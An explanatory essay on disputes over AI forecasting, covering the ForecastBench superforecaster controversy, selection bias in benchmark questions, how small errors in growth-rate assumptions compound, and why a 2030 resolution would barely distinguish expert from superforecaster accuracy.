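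A dispute over superforecasters shows how easily readers can confuse forecasts of a benchmark result with forecasts of AI progress in general. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on AI forecasting because their median date for AI to beat them on its benchmark, ForecastBench, was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them expected an early win because of the test's design. ForecastBench compares AI with human forecasts from 2024, includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, and gives AI systems a new chance every two weeks. If each attempt had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, for example, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts would be 64%.

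Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in defending them against machines, and the institute's full report did include these doubts. Still, Good Judgment's objection is fair, because "bullish" accurately describes the date the superforecasters gave but misrepresents what many of them thought it would mean.

The choice of questions may also exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. People write questions about benchmarks on which AI is improving or seems about to, and AI companies then work to raise those scores. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a broader list, the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. It found on a first look that the researchers' timing had been about right.

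Small errors in a forecast also grow over longer periods. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and a forecaster assumes five. Her forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and by a factor of 64 after ten. Her error in timing is smaller, since she would predict that the level actually reached in ten years would take twelve and a half. But she also has to guess what level AGI requires and whether the trend will last, and she can't check either guess against scores from a single year.

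A better test will come in 2030, when more of the 2022 tournament's questions close. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. Another four years without AGI would therefore barely help to decide which group to trust.
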